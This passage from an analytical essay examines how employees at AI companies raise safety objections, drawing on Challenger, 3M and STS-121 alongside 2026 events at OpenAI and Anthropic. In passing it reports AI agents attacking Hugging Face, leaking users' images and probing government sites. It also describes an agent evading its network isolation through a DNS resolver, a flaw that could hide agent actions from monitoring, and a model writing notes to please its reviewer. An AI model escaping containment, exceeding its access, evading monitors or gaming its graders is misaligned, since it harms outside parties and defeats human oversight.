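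When a developer uses a model only internally, there is little outside evidence of harm. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of development. During such a period, no customer or independent tester can confirm an employee's worry. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to describe how they use a model. But Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. A summary could therefore meet SB 53's requirement and still omit the fact that worried the employee.

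The paper proposes that developers disclose, among other things, which tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human guidance, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers could reasonably object that these details would help competitors, or help attackers and misaligned models get around the safeguards. The paper suggests publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This would answer most of the objection, but, as the paper concedes, regulators might still dislike what they learn, so a company with something embarrassing to report would still prefer to withhold it.

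### Where outside evidence strengthens dissent

A public release changes the objector's position because outsiders can then run their own tests. OpenAI's testers had only a vague feeling that the April 2025 GPT-4o update was off, but users made the problem obvious within days of its release. Charnock and colleagues say that developers now routinely report scores on public tests such as RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks. Outsiders can repeat such tests on a released model, although the tests are expensive and hard to run reliably.

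Outsiders learn from repeating a test only if they have the same model. AIWI's 2026 summary includes an allegation that Meta submitted a specially optimised version of a model to benchmarks instead of the version it released to the public. Outsiders can check a discrepancy like that by testing the public version. They can't test a model that stays inside the company, and even with a public model they may need years to detect slow effects on users.

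Logs can help with the internal cases. Unlike a cigarette or a stain repellent, an AI agent leaves a record of its messages and commands if the company saves them. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could establish how many agents had taken part and how many messages they had exchanged. An employee can direct an investigator to the evidence by giving the date and number of a test run, without carrying anything out of the building. But the company decides what to record and how long to keep it. Sattizahn testified that Meta had recordings and notes destroyed, so a rule against deleting logs during a safety dispute would be a valuable and inexpensive protection.

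An auditor can back up an employee's warning. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An employee who had already reported one of those weaknesses would have been much harder to dismiss afterwards. An auditor who finds nothing new can still confirm that an employee's measurements were sound, which Hansen spent about a year trying to prove.

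The auditor also needs someone outside the company to report to. An outside laboratory had found the contaminant in Red Cross blood before Hansen did. But Johnson, who compared the laboratory's head to a vending machine, had hired the laboratory for 3M, and it gave its results to 3M.

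## How faster development cycles change dissent

Employees and auditors need time to gather evidence, and by the time they have it, an AI developer may have replaced the model. Schedule pressure comes from a single date, so postponing the launch relieves it. But when releases are frequent, a company could set a comfortable date for every launch and still make release decisions faster than its staff can investigate their doubts.

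### How often developers release models

OpenAI took more than two years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the major releases of seven developers from then on. There were 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between one release and the next, by any of the seven, fell from 38 days to 8. Employees mostly deal with their own company's releases, so the gap within a company matters more for dissent. Segreto's figures imply that the average developer released a major model about every fifteen weeks in 2025 and every eight weeks in early 2026.

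The launch dates of two model families give similar intervals. The OpenAI dates come from 9to5Mac, and the Anthropic dates come from Releasebot's *Anthropic API Release Notes* and Anthropic's *Release notes*.

| Developer | Models | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | November 2025 to July 2026 | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 | 24 November 2025 to 24 July 2026 | About nine weeks |

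Some releases are closer together than these averages suggest. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking two days apart. The release counts are also much higher if they include smaller variants. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which appears to include them, lists 32 releases by OpenAI in 180 days, 18 by Google and 16 by Anthropic. Many variants probably need little new safety work, but someone still has to decide which ones need more.

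### When the objection comes too late

A laboratory study of what novices can do with a model's help might take ten weeks. If the company releases a model every seven weeks, the next one will be out before the study ends, and a manager can dismiss the result as outdated. That objection is usually weak because a newer model in the same family can generally do what the older one could, so the manager should have to explain what has changed.

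Reviewers can also fall behind when no single launch is rushed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks its models practise on during reinforcement learning, faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them. If reviewers can handle 100 environments a week and 120 arrive, 520 will be waiting after six months, more than five weeks' work. Postponing one launch would reduce that backlog only briefly.

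Legal remedies are slower still. If a company releases a model every six weeks and a retaliation complaint takes 18 months, the company will release 13 models before there is a ruling. At the intervals in the table, OpenAI would release about 11 and Anthropic about 9. The 18 months is an assumption, but not an especially pessimistic one, since Boisjoly's claims ended in 1988, two years after the Challenger accident.

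A complaint can even outlast the product. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 22 January 2027 as the date when Claude Opus 4.5 will be withdrawn from the company's service for developers, 14 months after launch. If an employee filed a complaint on launch day and it took 18 months to resolve, the ruling would come four months after the model had gone. The employee could still win back pay, which the law awards whatever has happened to the product. But the ruling could influence later releases only if the complaint concerned something the company still did, such as running tests without monitoring. A warning about a procedure therefore stays useful for longer than a warning about one model.

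### What an objector gains from a short cycle

Faster development also helps objectors, because events can prove them right while they still work at the company and the same managers are in charge. For the two OpenAI employees who warned about poorly monitored tests, this took only months. A company can also undo some mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days.

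Frequent releases also make caution cheaper. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a week more than the one it replaces. Skipping it costs $70 million if the next model is seven weeks away, but $520 million if it is a year away. Shorter gaps between releases therefore reduce C, the cost of delay in the earlier formula, so a smaller risk is enough to justify waiting. This assumes that customers don't leave for a competitor in the meantime, which is a serious worry in this industry.

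A safeguard that misses one release can go into the next. But a manager who doesn't want the safeguard at all can also easily promise it for "the next version." If leaving it out adds a 1% risk of a serious accident per release, leaving it out of five releases adds a total risk of almost 5%. An objector who accepts a postponement would be wise to get in writing which release will include the safeguard.

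After two years, someone at an AI developer who records a forecast before every release will have about fifteen to compare with what happened, while someone at a company that releases once a year will have two. The longer record is useful for common faults such as sycophancy, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

### How long the four warnings took to come true

The table compares the older cases with the warning about monitoring at OpenAI. Each starting date marks a well-documented warning or finding, but there may have been earlier ones. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the date The New York Times reported the OpenAI warning.

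| Case | Warning or finding inside the company | Visible harm | When the public learned of the warning or finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Boisjoly's memo, July 1985 | Six months later | Within weeks of the accident |
| Nicotine | Results ready to publish in 1983 | Smokers were already dying; the results concerned addiction | 1994, eleven years later |
| 3M | PFOS in the general public's blood, 1970s | No single moment; the EPA called it a likely cause of cancer in 2024 | 2000, at least twenty years later |
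| OpenAI | Two employees' emails, some months before July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 29 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack |

OpenAI's case looks much more like Challenger than like 3M, but that is partly because slow harms from recent AI models have not had time to appear. If someone at an AI company warned in 2024 about a harm that takes twenty years to appear, the table could not include that case yet.

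A faster release cycle does not make slow harms appear sooner, and it makes them harder for an objector to prove. If a model's effect on its users takes three years to show, OpenAI will have released about 22 more models by then at its recent pace. Users will have moved through several of them, so researchers will find it harder to tell which one was responsible.

### Harm that no later version can undo

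Withdrawing a model stops it from doing more harm but doesn't reverse what it has done. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users onto the internet. Nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. That harm was limited, but the harm from stolen model weights or a biological weapon can't be reliably undone either. A manager who promises to fix such a problem in the next version has not answered a dissenter's objection.

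Developers can reasonably argue that frequent releases make irreversible disasters less likely. Each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so problems should show up while they are still small. This argument holds if danger grows gradually and someone studies each model before the next one arrives. It is weaker if an ability appears suddenly or a model hides it during tests. Seven releases a year are also safer than one only if each carries less than about a seventh of the single release's risk. That may be the case, but a developer would have to show it.

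Dangers are hard to find before release in any case. After its own incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviour in pre-release testing "remains challenging".

### Near misses that come to look normal

The space shuttle also had a fast cycle by 1985, when NASA flew it about once every six weeks, close to OpenAI's recent pace. Engineers therefore got frequent evidence of O-ring damage, but it helped only those who saw it as a warning, and managers had come to see the damage as normal.

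A near miss should usually raise the estimate of risk, even though someone who counts only disasters would record it as a success. Suppose a company relies on two independent barriers to contain a model and believes that each fails once in 100 tests. It would then expect both to fail in the same test once in 10,000 tests. If the first barrier fails three times in thirty tests, a better estimate of its failure rate is one in ten, which raises the estimate for both failing together to one in 1,000.

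AI developers have had many such incidents. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Lau and colleagues note that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model reaching outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

The companies searched their records for these incidents and published many of them, which suggests they did not regard them as routine. But there are some signs of the older pattern. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. People who see many false alarms can easily start to assume that the next alert will be false too. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing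 a flag.

### The pauses in training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026, which gives some evidence on whether anyone can stop a fast cycle.

| Start | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | All changes to its main training environments | About a month |
| Late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
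| After the incidents it reported in July | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some remained paused on 31 August |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |

These stops were partial. Launches mostly continued, and most of the paused work resumed within about one release interval. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow development of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 28 August, it started training a significantly more powerful model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). It began releasing Astra 27 days after the announcement, starting with selected business customers, as Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*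 reported.

OpenAI did not find every weakness during its first pause, possibly because the pause was too short. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn concluded that the new security measures OpenAI had announced 33 days earlier were insufficient. That was true at least for network access, although one agent questioning a chatbot is a far smaller failure than hundreds attacking a company.

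OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but OpenAI itself decides when it is met. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

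The April freeze at Anthropic is the most encouraging case for safety staff because it came before the July incidents. The company used the freeze to rebuild its review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems. That same month, its security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work.

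Technical staff can evidently interrupt a fast cycle without an accident to cite. But the evidence is Anthropic's own account, published when the company had good reason to look careful. Anthropic also admits that the effort missed outside evaluations, where the July incidents took place.

An objection raised during training is far easier to accept than one made the week before a launch, because acting on it disrupts much less work. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please whoever scored it. They went back to an earlier copy of the model, discarded three days of training and changed the training environments.

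The companies made all these decisions themselves. According to Lau and colleagues, Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A company may lose customers to its rivals if it pauses alone, and may have to defend the agreement in court if it arranges with them to pause together.

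Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses only once most of the work had resumed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

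Pausing may become harder for companies with public shareholders. Heath (2026) thought in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's August measures would probably have caused a strong market reaction if its shares had been publicly traded. Anthropic has since gone public, so its executives now have to consider how the market might react whenever someone asks them to stop.

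## Resigning, staying and speaking as a group

Executives also have to consider how their staff will react. AI developers depend on researchers whom competitors would gladly hire, so those researchers can threaten to leave in a way that the Thiokol engineers could not. It is less clear whether safety staff have this advantage, and whether a worried employee does more good by leaving or staying.

### Bargaining power in 1986 and in 2026

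Competition for the best AI researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep these researchers.

| Factor | Thiokol engineers, 1986 | AI staff, 2026 | Effect on an objector at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
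| Demand for their skills | They specialised in a booster that only Thiokol made | The best researchers are extremely scarce | Strengthens the objector, especially one who builds models |
| Other employers | A few rocket makers with the same government customers | Rival developers, start-ups and non-profits | Makes leaving easier, though rivals are in the same race |
| Company shares | Not known to have played a part | Can be most of a family's wealth | Shares already earned can fund a departure; shares not yet earned discourage one |
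| Public attention | None before the accident | One resignation post drew over 150 million views | Makes a public departure costly for the company |
| Number who agree | No engineer spoke in favour of launching | More than 1,100 signed a joint statement | Makes it harder to isolate the objector |

The scarcest people Curi describes are scientists who push the limits of what models can do, and they are not necessarily the ones who raise safety concerns. Losing one of them may delay the next model. A manager in a hurry has less reason to fear the resignation of an evaluator who keeps finding problems, because the model may then come out sooner. Safety staff have the most bargaining power when colleagues who build the models might leave with them.

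A collective threat to leave can be powerful. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within days. But these employees were defending a chief executive against his board, and their shares were probably worth more if he returned. No comparable threat over a safety measure has become public.

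Shares can make it easier or harder to resign. Suppose a researcher has vested shares worth $3 million and earns another $1 million in shares each year. The vested shares could support a family for a long time, which makes it easier to resign. But leaving now instead of in four years means giving up $4 million. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He criticised both companies, so his warning was more likely to cost him money than to earn him any.

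The Thiokol engineers agreed with one another, but four managers made the decision without them, and the engineers could not withhold anything the managers needed that night. AI researchers can withhold their work, but this takes months to have any effect, so it is a poor way to stop a launch planned for the following week.

### Why the threat of leaving can be worth more than leaving

In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit can strengthen voice, but only until the person leaves. Those who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses the members most likely to complain.

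Suppose 10 people in a safety team of 50 would openly object to a dangerous release. If five of those 10 resign and the company hires five replacements, one of whom would object, the team is left with six objectors. The loss is greater if news of the resignations discourages applicants with similar concerns.

Hirschman also explained why people may stay too long. Someone who leaves an organisation whose decisions affect everybody still has to live with the results, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad product. This is a reason to stay and argue, and it grows stronger as the organisation becomes more dangerous, so it can justify staying indefinitely. Hirschman's example was the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but seldom resigned. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount.

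Safety staff could end up in the same position. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has "a lot of debate" internally and that this is good. It probably is, but a company can welcome debate without changing its decisions.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement's website later showed 1,171, and Nolan reported more than 1,300 by September. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

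They asked the U.S. government to back international work on ways, including technical methods and rules, to control the pace of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they asked nothing of their employers. They reasoned that the world might need the option to slow down to gain time, but that competition discourages each company and country from doing so alone.

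Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, so signing it was hardly dissent. An employee takes little risk by signing something the chief executive has also signed. But the signatures do show that a company's own experts want it to be possible to slow down, which makes it harder for executives to dismiss the idea as an unrealistic one from outsiders.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. An employee who worries in private can now see that more than a thousand others worry too, and that they all know this about one another. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. That would have been a demand on employers, but it appears only in his personal comment. A thousand signatures under a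 specific demand that a chief executive opposed would test the staff's bargaining power much better.

### The resignations of 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and was not on a safety team. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that can improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had, but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to force it to cut corners later.

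Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with part of this while keeping his job. He wrote that people there really believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff worry more than junior ones. In his view, commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would take the lead stop companies from acting on that worry. In these remarks, both men supported Coxon's account of the danger, but neither called Anthropic irresponsible.

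Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he explained his reasons in September 2026. He was moving to METR, where he would continue testing a developer's models from outside the company. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that politicians will not restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening.

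David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. His complaint was more specific than Coxon's. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He also thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could have answered the point about launches by saying how much time testers now get.

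How specific a resignation was did not determine how much attention it received. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", but he didn't say why he was leaving (CNN, 2026). Coxon's post reached far more people. Fortune (2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, because by then most Americans opposed new data centres and were readier to hear criticism of AI. Even so, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do about the danger. If public pressure comes without a specific request, a company has good reason to say something reassuring but no particular change to agree to.

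### The dispute over leaving

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, addressed the staff of AI companies directly that October. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, rests his advice on four premises:

- The leading companies are taking a risk of catastrophe that nobody should accept.
- Safety work inside them does not slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship.
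- No company or country is prepared to build such AI safely, so none can justify racing by saying that its rivals would be worse. Regulation will not arrive in time either.
- Non-profit projects outside the companies could find a safer path, but they lack time and people.

Many of those who stay already accept that the risk is too high. Bengio goes further, writing that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. That would seem to rule out his own plan to build safer AI unless the plan carried no such risk. His argument doesn't need such a strict rule, since a 10% chance of extinction is far too high by almost any standard.

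The main disagreement is about how much influence insiders have. In September 2026, the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped by alignment tests that somebody at OpenAI had to design and run. But the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring got it only after the attack on Hugging Face. Both facts are compatible with Bengio's view, because staff can prevent particular accidents without slowing the race.

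*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) contains some of the best evidence for staying, although Zarkesh himself resigned. He led an infrastructure team at Anthropic and left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. But he credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He does not think the company has to be harmful, and he believes it is now extraordinarily well placed to influence how AI develops, provided that its staff question some of their assumptions.

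One of those assumptions is about who would take their place. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The effect of one person's leaving depends on the replacement. Suppose a careful evaluator would persuade managers to delay 10% of the releases that ought to wait, and the replacement would persuade them to delay 4%. Leaving then lowers the share delayed by six percentage points, not ten. If the replacement would be just as good, resigning would neither reduce safety nor hurt the company, so it would have to do good in some other way, such as by informing the public.

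The same argument about whole companies is harder to check. Zarkesh warns that people who justify their work by the danger of their rivals have a motive to think badly of those rivals. Coxon also thought that Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. Zarkesh says he recognised the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he left, and Bengio admits that he ignored warnings for years because he loved his research. These admissions are useful, but people who have quit a job also have a motive to believe they were right to leave.

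The strongest reason to stay is access to information, and Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more of it. Former employees can't see new models and usually can't publish what they learned about the old ones. Those who move to an outside evaluator regain some access, but only as long as developers allow it.

Bengio founded one of the alternatives himself, the non-profit LawZero. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. This makes his offer of useful work outside the companies more credible, though he was also recruiting.

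His advice seems to suit capabilities researchers better than safety staff, because a pretraining researcher who leaves takes labour out of the AI race, while an evaluator who leaves removes a check on it. Some cases are borderline, since training a model to behave well also makes it easier to sell.

### Managers who agree and go ahead anyway

Thiokol's managers thought the joint would probably hold, so better evidence about cold O-rings might have changed their minds. At AI companies, managers often accept the general danger before anyone argues for it, so employees who raise it can hardly be called alarmists. Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

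But managers who accept the danger and continue have usually concluded that it would not fall if only their company stopped. More evidence of danger does not change that conclusion. The earlier formula depends on p − q, the amount by which waiting lowers the risk. Suppose a manager puts the chance of disaster at 10% if the company continues and 11% if it stops and a less careful rival takes the lead. Waiting then looks harmful however bad the disaster would be. If new test results raise the two figures to 20% and 21%, the decision stays the same.

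An objector in this situation has to show that waiting would lower the risk, either because it allows a particular repair or because rivals would wait too. Zarkesh points to a recent sign that rivals would wait. OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well the models predict text, to help establish a shared way of pacing development. Companies normally guard such figures, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would publish theirs. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, although he recognises that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its competitive position.

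Agreeing about AI in general is also much easier than acting on a specific warning. A chief executive can sign a statement about pacing in a minute, whereas extending monitoring to every internal test takes money and time. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former AI company employees, summarises their complaint that leaders listened earnestly, promised changes and did not act. The interviewees had chosen to leave, so colleagues whose requests succeeded are probably missing from the sample.

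The same gap appears in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, even though leaders such as Altman and Amodei describe similar risks in public. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company may slow down or hold back even when it is costly, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model for more security work. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to slow down than the assurance is, because it held up the company's own model.

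### What would show that staff changed a decision

The best evidence would be a case in which staff asked for something specific, the company soon reversed its plan to do otherwise, and nothing else explains the reversal. None of the 2026 cases fully fits this description.

| What staff did | What they asked for | What followed | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group | In effect, an end to support for it | OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give it another $25 million | Political backlash against AI |
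| Over 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Government support for tools to pace AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and paused some training that summer | The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents |
| Coxon resigned in public | Nothing specific | Public attention surged, and chief executives called for a slowdown | The same incidents |
| Two OpenAI employees emailed executives | Better monitoring of tests | OpenAI required it months later | The attack they had warned about |

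The cancelled donation is the clearest success, but it concerned politics, not model safety. Researchers also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI towards supporting AI bills in Illinois and California, while the company said its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology. Nolan reports that the training pauses were partly a response to growing concern among staff. The companies were also investigating serious accidents at the time, so it is impossible to tell how much the staff's concern contributed.

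Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to the public attention Coxon had attracted. But a call for everyone to slow down doesn't commit any one company to act. Evidence that a departure had worked would have to be something like a developer fixing a weakness that Benton finds while at METR, or OpenAI deciding to space out its launches for the reasons Robinson gave.

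Evidence that staying works is mostly in company files. Developers could publish how many formal objections they received before each release and how many of these changed the date, the safeguards or the decision itself. Until they do, employees who stay in order to change things could test their own influence by writing down which decision they hope to change, by what date, and what they will do if they fail. If a year passes and they can't point to a single decision they changed, they probably have less influence than they thought, and the case for leaving becomes stronger.

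## Telling sound warnings from false alarms

A warning that changes a company's decision does good only if it is sound. The engineers and scientists in the older cases were mostly right, but that is largely why they are remembered. There is little record of people who warned against launches that then went well. An AI company that studied only the famous cases could conclude that it should give way to every objection, including mistaken ones.

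### Why the famous objectors were right

Selection bias occurs when the way people pick cases affects what the cases seem to show. For a dispute like Challenger to reach the textbooks, an engineer has to object, managers have to go ahead, and the product has to fail. Investigators also work backwards from an accident, searching years of memos for one about the part that failed. In a large organisation they will often find one, but they have little reason to count the memos about parts that held.

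Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who thought they knew how the war had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not. Boisjoly's memo can seem more decisive to readers today, who know about the explosion, than it did to a manager in 1985, for whom it was one of many worries about the shuttle.

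The famous cases therefore can't show how often engineers are right. They are better evidence of how organisations handle a warning. Mulloy and Kilminster treated inconclusive data as a reason to launch, and that reasoning would have been just as poor if the joint had held. But studying only cases that ended badly also affects claims about causes. If managers make engineers prove that a launch is unsafe, and many such launches go well, then that demand is a weaker sign of danger than Challenger makes it look. Checking this requires cases in which managers overruled an objection and nothing went wrong.

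### How often an objection is right

If 2% of 1,000 releases have a severe flaw, and staff object to 80% of the flawed releases and 10% of the sound ones, they object to 16 of the 20 flawed releases and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 16 of their 114 objections, or 14%, are right, even though these staff are fairly good at their jobs.

Stopping can still be the right response. The earlier rule compares the risk with the cost of delay divided by the cost of disaster. Under that rule, a 14% risk justifies waiting if a disaster costs more than about seven times as much as a delay, assuming that staff use the delay to find and repair the flaw. If a disaster costs twenty times as much as a delay, stopping for every objection causes 114 delays but prevents losses equal to the cost of 320. If a disaster costs only five times as much, the prevented losses equal the cost of only 80 delays, and the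 company would do better to ignore the objections.

The answer depends heavily on the percentages, which are assumptions. The table changes them one or two at a time.

| Situation | Releases with a severe flaw | Staff object to flawed releases | Staff object to sound releases | Chance that an objection is right | Stopping pays if a disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% | 7 delays |
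| Rarer flaws | 0.1% | 80% | 10% | 0.8% | 126 delays |
| Staff who object too readily | 2% | 80% | 50% | 3% | 32 delays |
| More accurate staff | 2% | 80% | 2% | 45% | 2 delays |
| Frightened staff | 2% | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3 to 4 delays |

Frightened staff speak up only when they are nearly certain, so their objections are right twice as often as in the original example. But the staff say nothing about 16 of the 20 flawed releases. When a manager finds that objections usually turn out to be justified, the reason may be that the team is afraid to raise doubtful ones.

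Agreement between objectors makes a warning more credible if they reached their views separately. In the original example, two independent objections raise the chance of a flaw from 14% to 57%. Colleagues who have all read the same test report aren't independent, so nine more signatures on a memo may add little to the first.

### The shuttle mission STS-121

In June 2006 about twenty senior NASA officials voted on whether to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. The two who voted no were Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer (Kestenbaum, 2006). This would be only the second shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia, and both men feared that foam from the fuel tank might again strike the shuttle. Their concern was 37 pieces of foam called ice-frost ramps, which covered metal brackets on the tank.

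The largest piece known to have come off a ramp in flight weighed 0.09 pounds (about 40 grams). Computer models suggested that pieces twice as heavy could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. NASA's engineers rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", meaning that the ramps would probably destroy a shuttle within 100 flights. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally rated as an unacceptable risk. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (Bergin, 2006) reported that the two officials were not alone, and that a safety panel at the Marshall Space Flight Center had disagreed with the tank's builder, Lockheed Martin, and pushed for that rating.

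Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. He thought the rating was too severe and argued that the crew was in no immediate danger, because astronauts in a damaged shuttle could wait at the International Space Station for rescue. He also had a deadline, since the government planned to stop funding the shuttle in 2010 and NASA needed it to finish the station. O'Connor and Scolese each signed the launch certificate with a handwritten note saying they were officially "no-go" but did not object to the flight, because the foam did not threaten the crew.

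Griffin's argument had a gap, because a rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor admitted that launching one would be a tough call. But a short delay might not have helped either, because waiting would have reduced the risk very little until somebody found a better design. Spaceflight Now reported that when NASA tested a redesigned ramp in a wind tunnel, a large chunk blew off, while the old design lost only a little foam under similar conditions.

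Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely. The next mission was due in August (Kummer and Stevens, 2016, *STS-115 Lightning Hot Seat*). The safe landing is almost no evidence that O'Connor and Scolese were wrong. If "probable" means a 50% chance over 100 flights, the risk on any one flight is about 0.7%, so even someone who accepted the rating would have expected Discovery to return. SpaceNews reported that NASA planned at most 18 flights, including Discovery's July flight. At the same rate, the chance of losing a shuttle over 18 flights was about 12%.

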